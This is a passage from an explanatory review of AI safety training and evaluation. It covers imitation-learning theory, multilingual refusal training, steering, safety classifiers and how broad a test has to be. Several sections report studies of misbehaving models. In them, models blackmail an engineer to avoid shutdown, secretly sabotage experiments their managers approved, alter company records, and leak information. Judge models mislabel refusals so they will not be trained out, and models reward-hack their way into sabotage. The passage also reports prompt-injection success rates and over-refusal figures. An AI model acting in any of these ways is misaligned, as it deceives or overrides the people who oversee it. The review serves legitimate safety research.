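- A technical condition ensures that at least one of those solutions matches the safe agent's behaviour for some range of tasks.

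The first step puts a ceiling on the constant without safety:

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}) \le 2\|A\|\,\|B\|\,\|R^{-1}\|\left(1 + 2\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)$$

Here ‖*A*‖ is the most that *A* can stretch a list of numbers, and likewise for the other matrices. The second step finds a floor for the constant with safety. Combining the two gives the main result:

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\,\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

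The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how close *A*, *B* and *R* come to reaching their extreme values in the same one-number problem.

If α, ‖*B*‖ and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the fraction is 1/(6‖*A*‖), and the first assumption requires ‖*A*‖ to be below about 0.26. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.05, the safe rule's constant is at least 3.3 times the other constant. When ‖*A*‖ is 0.2, the fraction is only 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that safety is harder. The guarantee is strongest for systems that return to rest almost immediately, where an ordinary controller has little to do. But in simulations, the safe rule consistently had the larger constant, even when the assumptions failed.

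Slutzky and colleagues also tested a simulated drone and a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which learned customer-records tasks by copying GPT-5.2. Errors on the training tasks were low or similar with both teachers. The table gives the errors on new tasks.

| Error on new tasks | Teacher ignores safety | Safe teacher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | 14.2 | 1,265.5 | 89 |
| Drone avoiding banned areas | 24.8 | 144.7 | 5.8 |
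| Drone resisting disturbances | 24.8 | 194.2 | 7.8 |
| Language model | 16.9 | 25.9 | 1.5 |

The effect is much smaller in the language model than in the setting the proof covers. The experiment also cannot show that safety itself is the cause. The safe teacher followed extra rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal information, and any other set of extra rules might have been as hard to generalise.

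The argument is about carrying out legitimate tasks safely, not refusing harmful ones. A refusal can be much the same whatever the request, so it may generalise more easily. The theory also covers only imitation learning. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that more demonstrations on a limited set of tasks will be enough.

### Teaching a model why

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about demonstrations through work on its own models. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether training for other abilities had produced it, or whether the safety training had a gap.

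They think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's training data on avoiding harm was ordinary chat without tool use. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

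Kutasov and colleagues also found that behaviour kept improving during later reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the first two causes. But that test used only training tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so the result gives little evidence about whether training for other abilities, such as coding, contributed to the problem.

To find a remedy, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in test scenarios.

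| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the roughly 10,000 examples in the second row had only a small effect, even though the AI resisted the temptation in every one. For the third row, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values while it wrote the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The model gave its reasons in the visible answer, not in a hidden chain of thought. Results were similar when the datasets were cut to the same number of examples, so the difference was not due to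 dataset size.

The advice dataset was the most efficient, although it looked least like the test. In its examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, without tools. The model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test without a matching improvement elsewhere, so such training risks hiding a problem that remains.

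The quality of the answers made a large difference. Anthropic had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in ways other than the reasons they gave, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons.

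In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the role of format separately. They kept the user's harmful requests the same but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. With these additions, results on the misbehaviour tests improved faster. They call this effect "small but significant" in the detailed results, but write in the introduction that the change substantially reduced misbehaviour. Since tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

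Chat about other people's dilemmas fixed the problem, so the lack of tools in the training data was probably not the only cause. A better explanation is that ordinary chat data had taught the model too little about why harmful actions are wrong, and that the missing formats made this worse.

The main results don't show how often the models refused harmless requests. Most of the experiments used two sizes of Claude model, and other developers' models might respond differently.

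### Failures that remained

Training for other abilities can create misbehaviour that chat-based safety training doesn't remove. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025), a model learned to exploit flaws in how coding tasks were scored, which is called *reward hacking*. It then began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the reward hacking.

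The cause here was not simply a gap in the safety data, so Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack.

Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards did very well on the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then tested models from six companies for other failures and found four kinds. They ran each agent scenario 20 times per model.

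In one scenario, managers had overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Many models intervened openly without permission, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Opus 4.8 in five.

In another scenario, a company founder asked an agent to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.6 in eight, Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake and used the founder's laptop to warn investors without permission.

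A third scenario concerned leaking confidential information about a misleading safety claim. Claude Opus 4.5 coached a hesitant employee on how to raise the matter outside the company. Models rarely leaked the information themselves. Opus 4.7 did so in three runs, and six other models once each.

The fourth failure concerned judge models. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 conversations in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When they told the judge that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they said that the opposite label would be penalised, the rate on the same conversations fell to 3.3%.

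A stricter definition of the labels reduced the Claude judges' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had made far fewer errors even with the original definition. However, the conversations involved values that Claude models tend to defend, so the result doesn't show that other companies' models are generally more reliable judges.

These failures raise the possibility that training a model to reason about its values also makes it more likely to act on them against instructions. Lynch and colleagues did not test this. They also chose scenarios that produced failures, and tailored some to particular models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in normal use.

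Good scores on the original tests may not be fully reliable either. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Anthropic had trained that model directly on scenarios resembling the test.

### Do text refusals reduce harmful tool calls?

Training a model on ordinary written refusals might also reduce its harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this on seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models had a tool that fetched a web page, and the test included 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant web address.

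The training set contained 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the examples included a tool call, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. Training reduced the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, these three models had made calls for 70% to 90% of the harmful requests. After training, they still made calls for 95% to 99% of harmless requests to summarise the same pages.

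In the other four models, the safety training did not transfer cleanly. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls dropped to 80.7%. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and trained each model only once, so different settings might have worked better.

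Fewer tool calls don't always mean less harm. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly using information learned in earlier training. Fetching a page is also less consequential than sending money or deleting a file. Text refusals can affect tool use, but a developer would need to check both the calls and the answers for each model.

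### Training in more languages

*RefusEU*, the dataset of requests in 12 European languages, allows a direct comparison of refusal training in English and in many languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* trained two Llama models, whose refusal direction had already been removed, on pairs of answers in which the preferred one was a refusal. The table gives the average unsafe response rate in the six languages the paper classes as low-resource, such as Slovenian and Latvian.

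| Training data | Number of pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | – | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| English and five other major languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All languages except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

English training alone removed most of the unsafe answers in both models. Adding other languages helped the larger model a lot. In Slovenian, its unsafe response rate was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model did worst with all 12, although the paper describes that dataset as the best for both models.

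The number of examples grew along with the number of languages, so part of the larger model's improvement may come from having 12 times as much data. Both models had also received Meta's safety training before their refusal direction was removed, so they may have relearned refusal more easily than a model without that training. The training requests were all harmful, and the evaluation measured harmful answers, general knowledge and fluency but not over-refusal, so a model that had started refusing harmless requests that sound sensitive could still have scored well.

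Neuwinger and colleagues measured that trade-off by training small models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages, first by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation on the models' own answers. The table compares each instruction-tuned model before and after both stages, using translated HarmBench requests and a standard school mathematics test.

| Before → after | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
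|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

All four models became safer, but Olmo began to refuse about one in five harmless requests, even after the preference stage had lowered that rate from 28.4%. All four models' mathematics scores also fell by between 7 and 16 points, which Neuwinger and colleagues think may reflect the quality of the general training data they mixed in.

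The gains look smaller on tests built in other ways. On a multilingual test of toxic text, Llama and the older Apertus model scored slightly worse, and the other two slightly better. Llama's over-refusal barely changed on the translated requests but rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate test. A judge model found that about a fifth of the OR-Bench requests were in fact harmful, so some of those refusals may have been correct. Even so, the training seems to have worked best on requests built like those in its own data.

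Multilingual training doesn't always help. Wu and Brandao compared English and Italian and found that English-only fine-tuning sometimes failed to make small models safer in Italian, and made some less safe. Fine-tuning in both languages repeatedly did worse than other methods, while changing the prompt was generally effective.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning can weaken safety even as the refusals in the data strengthen it. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained small models on harmless data in various languages. Gemma-3-1B complied with many more harmful requests, often twice as many, after training in any language except Irish. Llama-3.2-1B always became less safe in English, but results in the language of the training data were mixed. A safety dataset may therefore help only if its refusals strengthen safety more than the rest of its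 data weakens it.

### Training on reasoning about safety

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI taught models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about the relevant rules before answering. The paper reports that this made the models harder to manipulate, reduced over-refusal and improved behaviour in situations outside the training data. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that teaching reasons generalises better than giving examples of good behaviour alone, although the two companies taught the reasons in different ways.

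Reasoning about safety in English may still carry over imperfectly to other languages. Al Sahili (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language. The safety data came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples that include reasoning based on safety policies. The table gives the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two tests of harmful requests.

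| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

In Al Sahili's experiments, most of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the requests, although the paper emphasises the benefit of translating the reasoning. Translating the reasoning as well added only 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other. Differences that small could easily be noise, since the experiments used a single small model and an automated judge. The model trained on translated reasoning often did better even in English, which suggests that variety in the data helped it learn behaviour that depends less on wording.

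The experiment measured only safe answers to harmful requests, so its cost in over-refusal is unknown.

### Steering a model as it answers

If a model detects harm in a low-resource language but doesn't act on it, a developer may be able to correct the response without retraining. Aziz and colleagues built a method for this from the harmfulness direction they had found in high-resource languages. A small classifier uses the model's activations to classify each request as harmful or harmless. The method adds the direction to the activations for harmful requests, which makes refusal more likely, and removes it for harmless ones. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples to set the classifier for a new language.

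They compared it with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which received the same data. The figures are averages over three models and six low-resource languages.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.8% |
| New method, no examples in the target language | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| New method, 64 examples | 67.2% | 12.7% |
| CAST, 64 examples | 51.9% | 18.3% |
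| AdaSteer, 64 examples | 59.6% | 52.8% |

With the examples, the new method raised the refusal rate by 23 points for harmful requests and by only about three for harmless ones. It hardly changed scores on a multilingual knowledge test and slowed the models by at most 2.2%. But the models still failed to refuse a third of harmful requests, and the results varied widely. In Swahili, Gemma's refusal rate rose from 86.2% to 96.7%, while in Amharic, Qwen's rose from 4.4% to only 32.2%.

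The method needed the 64 examples to work on Llama. Without them, Llama's average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 24.3%. The classifier probably misclassified some harmful requests as harmless, and the method then removed the signal that might have led the model to refuse them.

The test also probably understates how much the method worsens responses to harmless requests, because it used everyday instructions rather than harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial model available only through a chat window or an API.

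### Do safety classifiers transfer better?

A developer can also use a classifier to block requests, so the model doesn't have to refuse them. This would help when the classifier flags a request but the model complies despite steering, as Qwen often did in Amharic. The protection then depends on how well the classifier transfers.

Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding examples from one low-resource language to the classifier's training data, then applying the classifier to other languages. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.91 on both the added language and the others. For Qwen, it fell from 0.84 on the added language to 0.79 on the others, and for Llama from 0.80 to 0.63. A classifier that reads a model's activations may therefore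 inherit that model's weaknesses across languages.

The classifiers also worked on other sets of requests, again with large differences between models. The best one for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless requests, where guessing would score 50%) of 93% on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety, a set of requests from Indonesian settings. One classifier for Llama improved from 65% to 77% on MultiJail and from 56% to 71% on IndoSafety with a single calibration example.

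Using a larger classifier, OMNIGuard, did not solve the problem. Aziz and colleagues trained it on the same languages and examples as their own smaller classifiers, which did about as well or better, especially for Qwen.

Guard models can also disagree about what counts as harmful. *RefusEU* used Llama Guard and PolyGuard to label requests and answers. The two differed often enough that *RefusEU* kept only requests that both marked unsafe, and used a third model to settle disagreements about the final test answers.

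Blocking everything a classifier flags can deny users help with harmless requests. The detectors in *The Entanglement Wall* caught nearly all the harmful requests but also flagged most of the harmless ones on the same topics. A classifier may detect harmful requests in more languages than a model refuses them in, but to be useful it must also let through harmless requests, such as a pharmacist's question about a dangerous dose.

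## How wide does a safety evaluation need to be?

An evaluation can't cover every combination of language, format, subject, conversation length and tools in enough depth to rule out uncommon failures, so evaluators have to choose which combinations to test and decide how far the results apply to the rest. Developers now test many conditions separately but few in combination.

### The size of the problem

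As an illustration, suppose a developer wants to test a model in 80 languages, four input forms, three conversation lengths, with tools on or off, and on 15 types of harm. The number of combinations, or *cells*, is

$$80 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 15 = 28{,}800$$

Each cell also needs enough requests to reveal a failure. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this chance is about 5% for 300 trials, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Running 300 trials in each of the 28,800 cells takes 8.64 million responses from a single model. Adding as many harmless requests, to measure over-refusal, would double that number. Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.9 million responses from all 61 of their configurations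 together.

Even 300 trials may be too few. Ten answers to each of 30 requests don't count as 300 independent trials, because answers to the same request tend to be similar. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The 1% limit also holds only if the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge model misses half of them, as one did in Japanese, 300 trials with no recorded failures only show that the rate is below about 2%.

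Good test material is harder to get than the models' answers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for these models, so 8.64 million answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $173,000. Long conversations and agent tasks would cost far more, but a leading developer could probably still pay. For the test material, 300 different requests for each of 15 types of harm make 4,500 requests. Translating them into 79 other languages takes 355,500 translations, which somebody then has to check.

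### Covering every pair

Software testers face the same problem and often settle for covering every pair of conditions. A single test can cover several pairs. For example, a spoken request in Yoruba about fraud, made late in a long conversation where the model can use tools, covers ten pairs, including Yoruba with speech and fraud with tools.

Each cell covers only one pairing of a language with a type of harm, so covering every pairing in this example takes at least 80 × 15 = 1,200 cells. That is also enough, because each language appears in 15 cells, which can include all four forms, all three lengths and both tool settings. At 300 trials per cell, the total falls to 360,000 responses, about 4% of the number needed to test every combination.

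Testing fewer cells means missing some failures that occur only when three conditions combine. The 1,200 cells include only a quarter of the 4,800 combinations of language, harm and form. If a model fails only on spoken Yoruba requests about fraud, the design has a one-in-four chance of including that combination. It is unclear how common such failures are, because most experiments vary only one or two conditions. Pairwise testing also requires some follow-up investigation, since a failure in a cell doesn't show which of its five conditions caused it.

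### Choosing cells by use or by severity

Some cells matter more than others. One way to express this is to write the expected harm from a model as

$$\text{Harm} = \sum_c u_c \, p_c \, s_c$$

where *u* is the share of requests that fall in cell *c*, *p* is the failure rate there and *s* is the damage that a typical failure does. An evaluator can sample in proportion to *u*, to learn what ordinary users will experience, or give more weight to cells where *s* is high.

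OpenAI did something close to the first in its safety testing of GPT-6 Astra, running a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a sample of this size, a failure that occurs once in 18,000 tasks has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. But programming tasks from inside one company probably include few requests that are harmful or in low-resource languages, so even a very large sample of them reveals little about how a model handles either.

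The severity of the possible harm affects how many trials a cell needs, as well as which cells to choose. For help with a biological weapon, a failure rate of 1% may be far too high. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Expected use is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the combination of language, subject and format where a model is weakest. The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing languages by risk, using criteria that include the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, how little training text a language has, and whether hostile groups are active where it is spoken. It suggests three tiers, with full evaluations for the highest-priority languages, basic ones for a second group, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. It recommends a wider selection of languages for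 testing attempts to get past safeguards, since an attacker can use a language that few ordinary customers use.

### Predicting the cells nobody tested

A statistical model can also use results from the tested cells to estimate results in the untested ones. The best evidence that this works is that Zhang and colleagues' formula predicted results in a language left out of the data. Its AUROC averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910 depending on the language, while predicting from each model's average safety rate alone gave 0.701.

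This is a good result for a language with no data, but AUROC measures only how well the formula ranks requests. Without any answers in Swahili, the formula cannot estimate how difficult Swahili is overall, so it may rank the requests well and still be wrong about how often a model fails. An evaluator who wants to know whether the failure rate is 2% or 20% still has to test some Swahili requests.

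The formula also can't predict when a request will be unusually dangerous in one particular language. In the test with a missing language, removing the prompt-specific gaps from the formula made no difference to the AUROC. When Zhang and colleagues instead left out answers at random, the data usually still included other models' answers to the same request in the same language, and using the gaps raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.939. Knowing only the language and the type of harm isn't enough, because together they explained just 8.2% of the variation in the gaps. However, two patterns accounted for 53% of the variation, and the stronger one was common to all nine languages other than English. Testing each request in a few languages should therefore help to predict the results in the others.

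Prediction is also weaker for a new model family, where the formula's AUROC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from simply looking up other families' results. A company would most want predictions when releasing a very different model, but it would also have the least reason to trust them then.

Using the formula to predict results under conditions it has never included would be even riskier. Zhang and colleagues tested single typed requests without tools. A formula based only on chat results would have given no basis for predicting, for example, that most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals would disappear with tools while most of Gemma-4-12B's would remain.

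Prediction doesn't remove the need for repeated trials either. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the safety scores had a single underlying cause. The main statistical component recovered only 24% of the variance with one answer per request, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty. An evaluator who covers more requests by collecting too few answers to each may miss the pattern that makes prediction possible.

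### The average or the worst cell?

An average can hide a serious failure. If a model gives harmful answers to half of the requests in one of 1,200 combinations of language, subject and format, and to none elsewhere, its average unsafe response rate is 0.04%, but an attacker who finds that combination succeeds half the time.

*Prompt injection* provides a real example. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping an agent will read and follow them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time overall on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The rate was 0.0% when Fable used ordinary tools and 0.3% in coding, but 4.1% when it controlled a computer through the screen. For a company planning to let the model operate its staff's computers, the 4.1% figure is more relevant than the overall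 rate.

The failure rate in the worst cell is a more cautious measure, but chance inflates it. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 2% in all 1,200 cells, and an evaluator runs 30 trials in each. There is a 97% chance that at least one cell will show four or more failures, an apparent rate of 13% or higher. The worst result also tends to rise as evaluators add cells, which penalises developers who test widely. To correct for chance, evaluators can run fresh trials in the worst cells and report only those results. Developers can also publish the number of cells beside the worst result, so that readers don't compare the worst of ten with the worst of a thousand.

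The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on a single aggregate score. It recommends reporting separate results for each language, type of harm and method of getting past safeguards, along with how often graders disagreed. Deployers can then see the results for their own setting, though these are informative only if the sample in each group is large enough.

### What developers test now

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 is a detailed example of current practice. The single-request tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. In other tests, a second Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm. Anthropic ran each test with and without the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer chat service.

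| Fable 5.1: share of safe or appropriate results | Model alone | With claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests, single | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Child safety, single requests | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 60% | 94% |
| Elections, single requests | 99.7% | 100% |
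| Elections, conversations | 90% | 88% |

The model alone did worse in conversations than on single requests in all three subjects, but these gaps don't measure how its behaviour changes when the same request moves from one format to the other. A conversation passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout, and the criteria differed by subject. Anthropic's reviewers did find weaknesses specific to conversations. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

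The overall figure in the first row combines all seven languages. If the 112 combinations of language and policy area counted equally, a model that failed completely in one and never in the others would still score 99.1%. Fable 5.1 scored below Claude Opus 5 mostly because of one policy area, illegal drugs. Anthropic notes that it deliberately graded this area strictly and that many of the failing answers discouraged drug use.

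Anthropic also tests its models as agents. In Claude Code, its programming tool, it gave each model 61 malicious requests and 61 acceptable ones, ten times each. In a separate test, it gave the models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious coding requests, the lowest rate of the four models compared, but 93.8% of the harmful computer tasks, the highest. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the coding requests and 85.7% of the computer tasks, so anyone who ran only one of the tests would have wrongly predicted which of these two models refused more on the other.

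Each of these tests varies one or two conditions, so together they cover only a small part of the possible combinations. They measure how the model handles a single request in Hindi and how it handles malicious coding requests, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when the model uses tools in Hindi.

Later cards show why the separate results matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's performance on the standard safeguard tests as broadly comparable to Opus 5's, but in conversations it had improved on biological weapons and become worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it helped with acceptable security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests least often. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that Anthropic has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios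 based on real incidents. Anthropic's newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again has sections on harmful requests, agents and prompt injection, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI supplements its tests by monitoring GPT-6 Astra after release, with a system that looks for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power. Monitoring can reveal failures in combinations that nobody thought to test, but by then the model may already have acted. OpenAI also acknowledges that *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, limits what its alignment tests show about behaviour elsewhere. Testing more combinations doesn't solve that problem if the model recognises every test.

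### What industry bodies and governments expect

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on weapons and cyber risks. The brief recommends testing combinations of language, cultural context and the user's fluency or expertise, in addition to its tiers of languages. It also recommends tests with images and audio, and increasingly with tools. Developers should test the bare model and the finished product separately, because a failure in Hausa might come from the model, from a classifier that screens its answers, or from both.

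The brief is a useful statement of what the industry considers good practice, but it doesn't specify the number of languages for each tier or a minimum number of trials. Two developers could both follow it and run evaluations of very different sizes.

Governments and companies made broader promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, the commitments recognise the need to strengthen models' abilities in many languages and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. Promising to fill these gaps in coverage is easier than promising a particular level of safety in each language.

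The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers meet their obligations under the AI Act. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy rules including this code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The framework sets out how the company assesses and reduces *systemic risks* in each category. One category is harmful manipulation, where the thresholds concern how much of an influence campaign a model can run by itself. Organising tests by category makes a developer likely to cover each serious type of harm, but testing every category only in English could still miss a failure in Korean. Under the framework, Anthropic also brings in outside evaluators, who may test versions of a model with and without its safety training.

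Independent comparisons can also be broad in how many models and evaluations they cover. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced its Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026), with 56 models listed at launch. The index combines five evaluations, including one of the company's own that checks whether refusals withstand common ways of getting around them. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm and combines the two results into one score, giving refusals more weight.

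The index compares many models but covers few conditions. It concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as those involving child safety or weapons, and leaves malicious tool calls, privacy and bias for later versions. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model will act safely as an agent. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services but runs open models without safety classifiers, since a determined attacker could run them that way too. This is a sensible way to compare the risks of misuse, but it is less fair to a company that puts a good classifier in front of an open model.

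### The case against breadth

Wide testing is expensive mainly because few people are qualified to do it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a test on chemical weapons in Korean needs graders who know both chemistry and Korean. Some of the material falls under export controls, which limit who can read it and in which country, and each translator or translation service adds a risk of leaks. Translating existing English tests is cheaper, but a model trained on the originals may have an unfair advantage on the translations too.

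Evaluators also have to repeat the work for each new version, because results for one version may not apply to the next, as the changes between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 showed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within ten weeks in autumn 2026.

For a fixed number of responses, a wider evaluation also has fewer trials in each cell. With 36,000 responses, an evaluator can run 300 trials in each of 120 cells or 30 trials in each of 1,200. After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. An evaluator comparing two languages needs about 2,200 requests in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between unsafe response rates of 5% and 7%, although matched requests reduce this number. The governments' joint test of agents had 156 tasks per language, so a pass rate of 46% had a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way,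 even before the results were divided by type of task.

The objection is weaker for large failures, which take few trials to detect. If a model fails on half of the requests in a cell, five trials have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. Running five trials in all 28,800 cells takes 144,000 responses, less than half as many as the pairwise design with 300 trials per cell. An evaluator could begin with this sweep, then run the remaining trials in cells that show failures or where even a rare failure would be serious. Seah and colleagues recommend a small-scale version of this for agents, using quick runs on a few representative tasks to choose the settings before a full evaluation. In their cybersecurity test, one model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling an agent's token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

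Another, more basic argument for narrow tests is that people use products rather than bare models. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest score on single harmful requests of the five models Anthropic compared, but with the claude.ai prompt it was almost level with the best. In Gray Swan's prompt injection test, Anthropic's safety classifiers sent about half of the coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have measured what users of the product get.

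A deployment also has far fewer cells to test than a general model. A hospital with a text chatbot in Japanese and no tools has one language, one form and one tool setting. With three conversation lengths and 15 types of harm, that makes 45 cells, so 300 trials per cell would require 13,500 responses. The hospital could have its own doctors write the requests, use its own system prompt and check the answers properly.

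However, the hospital's users can still type in English or paste in code, so the hospital should also run some brief tests outside the intended setting. A developer that sells access to a model cannot know every product its customers will build, and one that releases the weights cannot make anyone keep the system prompt or the classifiers. Developers should therefore run wide, shallow tests of the model, and deployers should run narrow, deep tests of the product. A deployer can do this well only if the developer publishes results by language, format and tool setting, because an overall score doesn't show which weaknesses the product will inherit.
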